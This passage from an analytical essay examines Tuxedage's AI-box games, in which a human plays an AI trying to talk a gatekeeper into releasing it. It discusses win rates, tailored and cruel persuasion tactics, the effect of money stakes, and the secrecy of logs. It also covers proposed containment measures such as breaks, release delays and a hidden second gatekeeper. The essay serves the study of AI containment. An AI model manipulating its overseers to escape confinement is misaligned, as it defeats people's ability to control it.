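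Two further wins seem more likely. The December note appears below a 5 September note that had already counted the wins over Fjoelsvider and SoundLogic, so "two more" should mean two new ones. Tuxedage also tended to leave out the gatekeeper game. In the September report, Tuxedage mentions "my four (and hopefully last) games", which is correct only if we count games played as the AI.

The missing win may be a game against DEA7TH. Under Tuxedage's announcement of the SoundLogic game, someone offered to play gatekeeper and rated their own chance of losing as very low. A reply, probably by Tuxedage, reports beating DEA7TH as the AI over Skype. If Tuxedage wrote it, the anonymous game could be the "second" win since the losses. But "second" could also mean the second win ever as the AI, after SoundLogic, which would be consistent with a single further win.

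### How little a handful of games can establish

If Tuxedage had the same chance of winning each time he played as the AI, a 95% confidence interval gives the range of chances that fit the results reasonably well. A player with the lowest chance in the range would do this well or better only 2.5% of the time, and a player with the highest would do this badly or worse only 2.5% of the time. The last column below shows how often a weak player who wins 5% of games as the AI would do at least as well by luck. The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody knows the usual rate.

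| Stage | Wins as the AI | 95% interval for the win rate | Chance that a 5% player does at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the two losses | 1 of 2 | 1% to 99% | 10% |
| After 27 September | 1 of 4 | 1% to 81% | 19% |
| With one later win | 2 of 5 | 5% to 85% | 2% |
| With two later wins | 3 of 6 | 12% to 88% | 0.2% |

The losses ruled out very little except, narrowly, the 85% and 90% that Tuxedage had forecast, if those figures describe a general win rate. Two later wins would make 85% consistent with the record again. They would also make it much harder to dismiss Tuxedage as a weak player who got lucky, so it matters how we read the ambiguous notes.

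Even these wide ranges are too precise, because the games were not repeated trials under the same conditions. Tuxedage played the first four games as the AI under three sets of rules and prepared differently for each. The gatekeepers could also read the reports of earlier games.

The gatekeepers were also self-selected, since they all wanted to play. They tended to be confident, which may have made them stubborn. They were curious too, and one player in the comments thought that people without curiosity were unlikely to play, let alone pay to. Curiosity helps the AI player, who needs the gatekeeper to keep listening. Another commenter wondered whether LessWrong users were letting the AI out because they take arguments too seriously, which the commenter thought was less common elsewhere. It isn't clear whether an average person would be easier or harder to beat.

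### Was it skill?

Tuxedage offered readers two explanations of the record and declined to choose between them. The first was that Tuxedage had real skill but lost the last two games because of bad circumstances and handicaps. The second was that Tuxedage won by luck and then received praise from gatekeepers who had paid for the experience.

Alexei was sure that it was skill. He thought the other AI players he knew about had been insincere and hadn't tried very hard. Leotal's testimony from January also points to skill. Leotal had put the AI's chance at 3% before that game, came close to letting the AI out, and said that the AI would probably have won anywhere but in a chat channel. So all three gatekeepers who beat Tuxedage said that their games had been close, which is impressive, though it rests on their own impressions.

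The handicaps explain less, because only the game against Alexei had a rule change that hurt the AI player. Leotal won under the standard rules, after Tuxedage had spent hours planning and had asked people who knew Leotal about Leotal's personality. The anonymous gatekeeper won under rules that Tuxedage had written. The main obstacle in that game was Tuxedage's own published advice, which is not a handicap in the usual sense. Using a method of persuasion that depends on surprise still takes skill, but the method is less likely to work after the player has described it in public.

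The best evidence of skill is the later win against an anonymous gatekeeper, which came after the hints were public. But Tuxedage said almost nothing about that game or how the gatekeeper had prepared for it.

### Did gatekeepers talk up what they had paid for?

Tuxedage called the less flattering explanation "post-purchase rationalization", the tendency to think well of something because one has spent money on it. SoundLogic, Alexei and the anonymous gatekeeper all said the game had been worth the price, but someone who has paid $300 for an evening of unpleasant conversation has a motive to think so.

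This is a good reason to discount the compliments and the high estimates of how Tuxedage would do against an average person. It does not explain the results well, because SoundLogic did open the box, and later enthusiasm could not have caused that. It also fits Leotal poorly. Leotal described a narrow escape despite taking very little satisfaction in winning, and there is no sign that Leotal paid anything.

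Alexei's payment was also unusual. Tuxedage mentioned in a comment that Alexei gave to MIRI anyway and had worried before the game that the money would therefore change nothing. If the $300 came out of his usual donations, he had less spending to justify.

### Do AI players lose when real money is at stake?

One commenter concluded from Tuxedage's and Yudkowsky's games that the AI's chances seem to be zero once a nontrivial sum is at stake. The commenter also suggested that SoundLogic had not been persuaded at all and had given up a small sum out of respect for a good performance. SoundLogic's description of a lasting change in state of mind counts against this explanation, but an outsider can't rule it out.

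The claim of zero is literally false, because Yudkowsky won the first of his three higher-stakes games, though the gatekeeper in that game had tried not to care about the stakes. That gatekeeper said he would bet against Yudkowsky in any random high-stakes game. This included games against people eager to report their own win for internet credit, but not games against people who had put the money in escrow.

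In a game without a bet, a gatekeeper who becomes convinced that releasing the AI would be best for the fictional world has no reason left to refuse. A bet gives the same gatekeeper a reason to refuse even after accepting the whole argument, because releasing the AI would cost them real money. One commenter concluded that a game without stakes is more realistic, as long as the gatekeeper can really pretend to be in the situation. Another objected that the stakes of guarding an actual AI would be enormous. The former gatekeeper agreed but added that a real AI could also offer real benefits to whoever released it.

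The results are consistent with the theory, but there are too few games to test it. Among Tuxedage's first four games as the AI, the only win came in one of the two cheaper ones, which would happen half the time if money made no difference. Adding Yudkowsky's five games gives AI players three wins in four cheap games and one in five expensive ones. A split at least that lopsided would still occur by chance about one time in six.

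More data of the same kind would not help much, because too many other things changed along with the price. Tuxedage's two expensive games came after the published hints. One gatekeeper could rewrite the fictional world, and the other used deception. The high price itself attracted people who were sure of winning. The money may not even have given Alexei a reason to hold out, since paying MIRI another $450 might only have replaced a later donation. Leotal held out with apparently no money at stake.

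The former gatekeeper counted both money and status as outside motives. This further complicates the comparison, because a gatekeeper who plays under a known name risks embarrassment and an anonymous one risks much less. The later win against an anonymous gatekeeper is strong evidence against the claim about money if that person owed the full $6,000 Tuxedage was then asking, but it is consistent with the claim if Tuxedage waived the fee.

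To isolate the effect of money, someone would have to randomly assign stakes to similar gatekeepers facing the same AI player under the same rules. A volunteer to play the AI would probably be hard to find, given how Tuxedage felt after four games.

### The dispute over secret logs

Many of these questions would be easier to answer if Tuxedage had published the logs. After the SoundLogic game, Tuxedage said that publishing them was unlikely without "truly absurd amounts of money". After the losses, Tuxedage refused to publish them at any price. A reader pointed out that this refusal invited another AI-box game, in which someone would try to persuade Tuxedage to release the logs. Tuxedage was willing to play that game for two and a half hours at the usual fee.

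Yudkowsky argued for secrecy because reading a winning log would leave people feeling safe. A commenter on the SoundLogic game similarly said that people who can defeat one tactic think they can defeat the tactician. Tuxedage chose arguments to suit each gatekeeper, so a log would show only what worked on one person.

A log might also expose a gatekeeper's personal weaknesses, and it would show the AI player saying cruel things that look much worse out of context. Tuxedage confirmed that such concerns were among the reasons for keeping the logs secret. One reader thought that publishing the nastier methods could hurt onlookers and make LessWrong look awful. The anonymous gatekeeper's win adds a practical reason, because even general hints had helped that gatekeeper.

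The objection to secrecy is that it prevents the people the games were supposed to convince from checking the claim. A critic of Tuxedage's report on the two losses said that anonymous testimony without logs persuades no sceptic, and that the games change the minds only of people who already take AI risk seriously. Another reader suspected that players hide logs because the arguments look embarrassingly weak afterwards.

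The commenter with the most interesting objection accepted Yudkowsky's point about vanity but denied that it matters. Readers who can't believe an argument would work on them may still easily see that it would work on somebody else. People routinely accept that power corrupts, the commenter said, even when they think they would be honest dictators themselves. A collection of varied, successful arguments could therefore be good evidence that putting a human in charge of the box is a mistake.

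That seems right to me as far as it goes, but it answers only one of the reasons for secrecy.

 It does nothing for a gatekeeper whose private weaknesses are in the log.

Yudkowsky's reason is also weaker for the two losses than for the win. Readers of a losing log would already know that the arguments had failed, so they could gain little false comfort from finding those arguments resistible. From the logs, they could have checked how close the games were and how often Alexei used his power over the fictional world. The concerns about privacy and lost surprise apply regardless of who won.

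In a later discussion, one commenter proposed a compromise: a trusted third party would read the log and publish only a few facts, such as whether the AI player simply bribed the gatekeeper. Tuxedage had already done something close to this by showing logs to Leotal and Alexei. But neither reported whether a gatekeeper had given in too easily, which is what a sceptic would most want to know. Tuxedage also offered to show Yudkowsky a log in exchange for one of his.

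### Does it matter that the AI player usually loses?

The former gatekeeper thought Yudkowsky's two losses showed "the absence of any persuasive superpower". He had let the AI out himself and still supported keeping AIs confined where it makes sense. The reply was that a security system is only as strong as its weakest point, so winning most games is the wrong standard. If an AI has a 1% chance of talking its way out, no other precaution can make the box more than 99% secure.

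If each conversation independently carried a 1% risk of release, 100 conversations would carry a 63% risk of at least one release. A researcher would need about 300 gatekeeper wins in a row to be 95% confident that the risk is below 1% per conversation, and Tuxedage's losses amount to three wins.

The former gatekeeper answered that designers can make the dangerous situation rarer. A prisoner who faces execution for a failed escape may not try one with a 1% chance of success, and an AI might also hold back if failing would leave it worse off or behaving well would benefit it. His critic replied that prisoners do attempt such escapes when they have nothing better. The former gatekeeper said that the alternative should then be made fairly good. This is a sensible aim, but designers would need to know what the AI wants.

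Designers could also make persuasion itself harder. A commenter on the SoundLogic game suggested planned breaks, a delay before any release, and a second gatekeeper whose existence the AI doesn't know about. These measures target the methods Tuxedage had described, which relied on speed and on arguments tailored to one person. Another commenter doubted that breaks would stop a better mind than Tuxedage's from keeping up the pressure. No game in the table tested any of these measures.

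### From a human player to an oracle AI

Tuxedage also doubted how much the games proved, because most LessWrong readers already agreed that boxing was a terrible way to handle an oracle AI. Tuxedage's gatekeepers had accepted before playing that such an AI might beat them, whereas Yudkowsky had looked for people who denied it. Even two wins would therefore have changed few minds about boxing.

In January, Tuxedage had argued that if a human who types slowly could nearly win, a superhuman AI would win easily, because it would think faster and have months or years to work on many different guards. But Tuxedage could ask Leotal's acquaintances about Leotal, while a boxed AI, as a commenter noted, would know only what its captors let it know. The game therefore doesn't establish a clear minimum for what a real AI could do.

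Researchers can now measure AI persuasion directly, without asking a person to play the machine. Clark, in *Import AI 414*, described an experiment in which the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than humans at leading people toward both correct and false answers. This is better evidence about AI than anything Tuxedage could have produced. But the experiment tested which answers people gave, whereas a gatekeeper knows in advance which request to refuse, so we can't tell from this how often an AI would get a determined gatekeeper to open the box.
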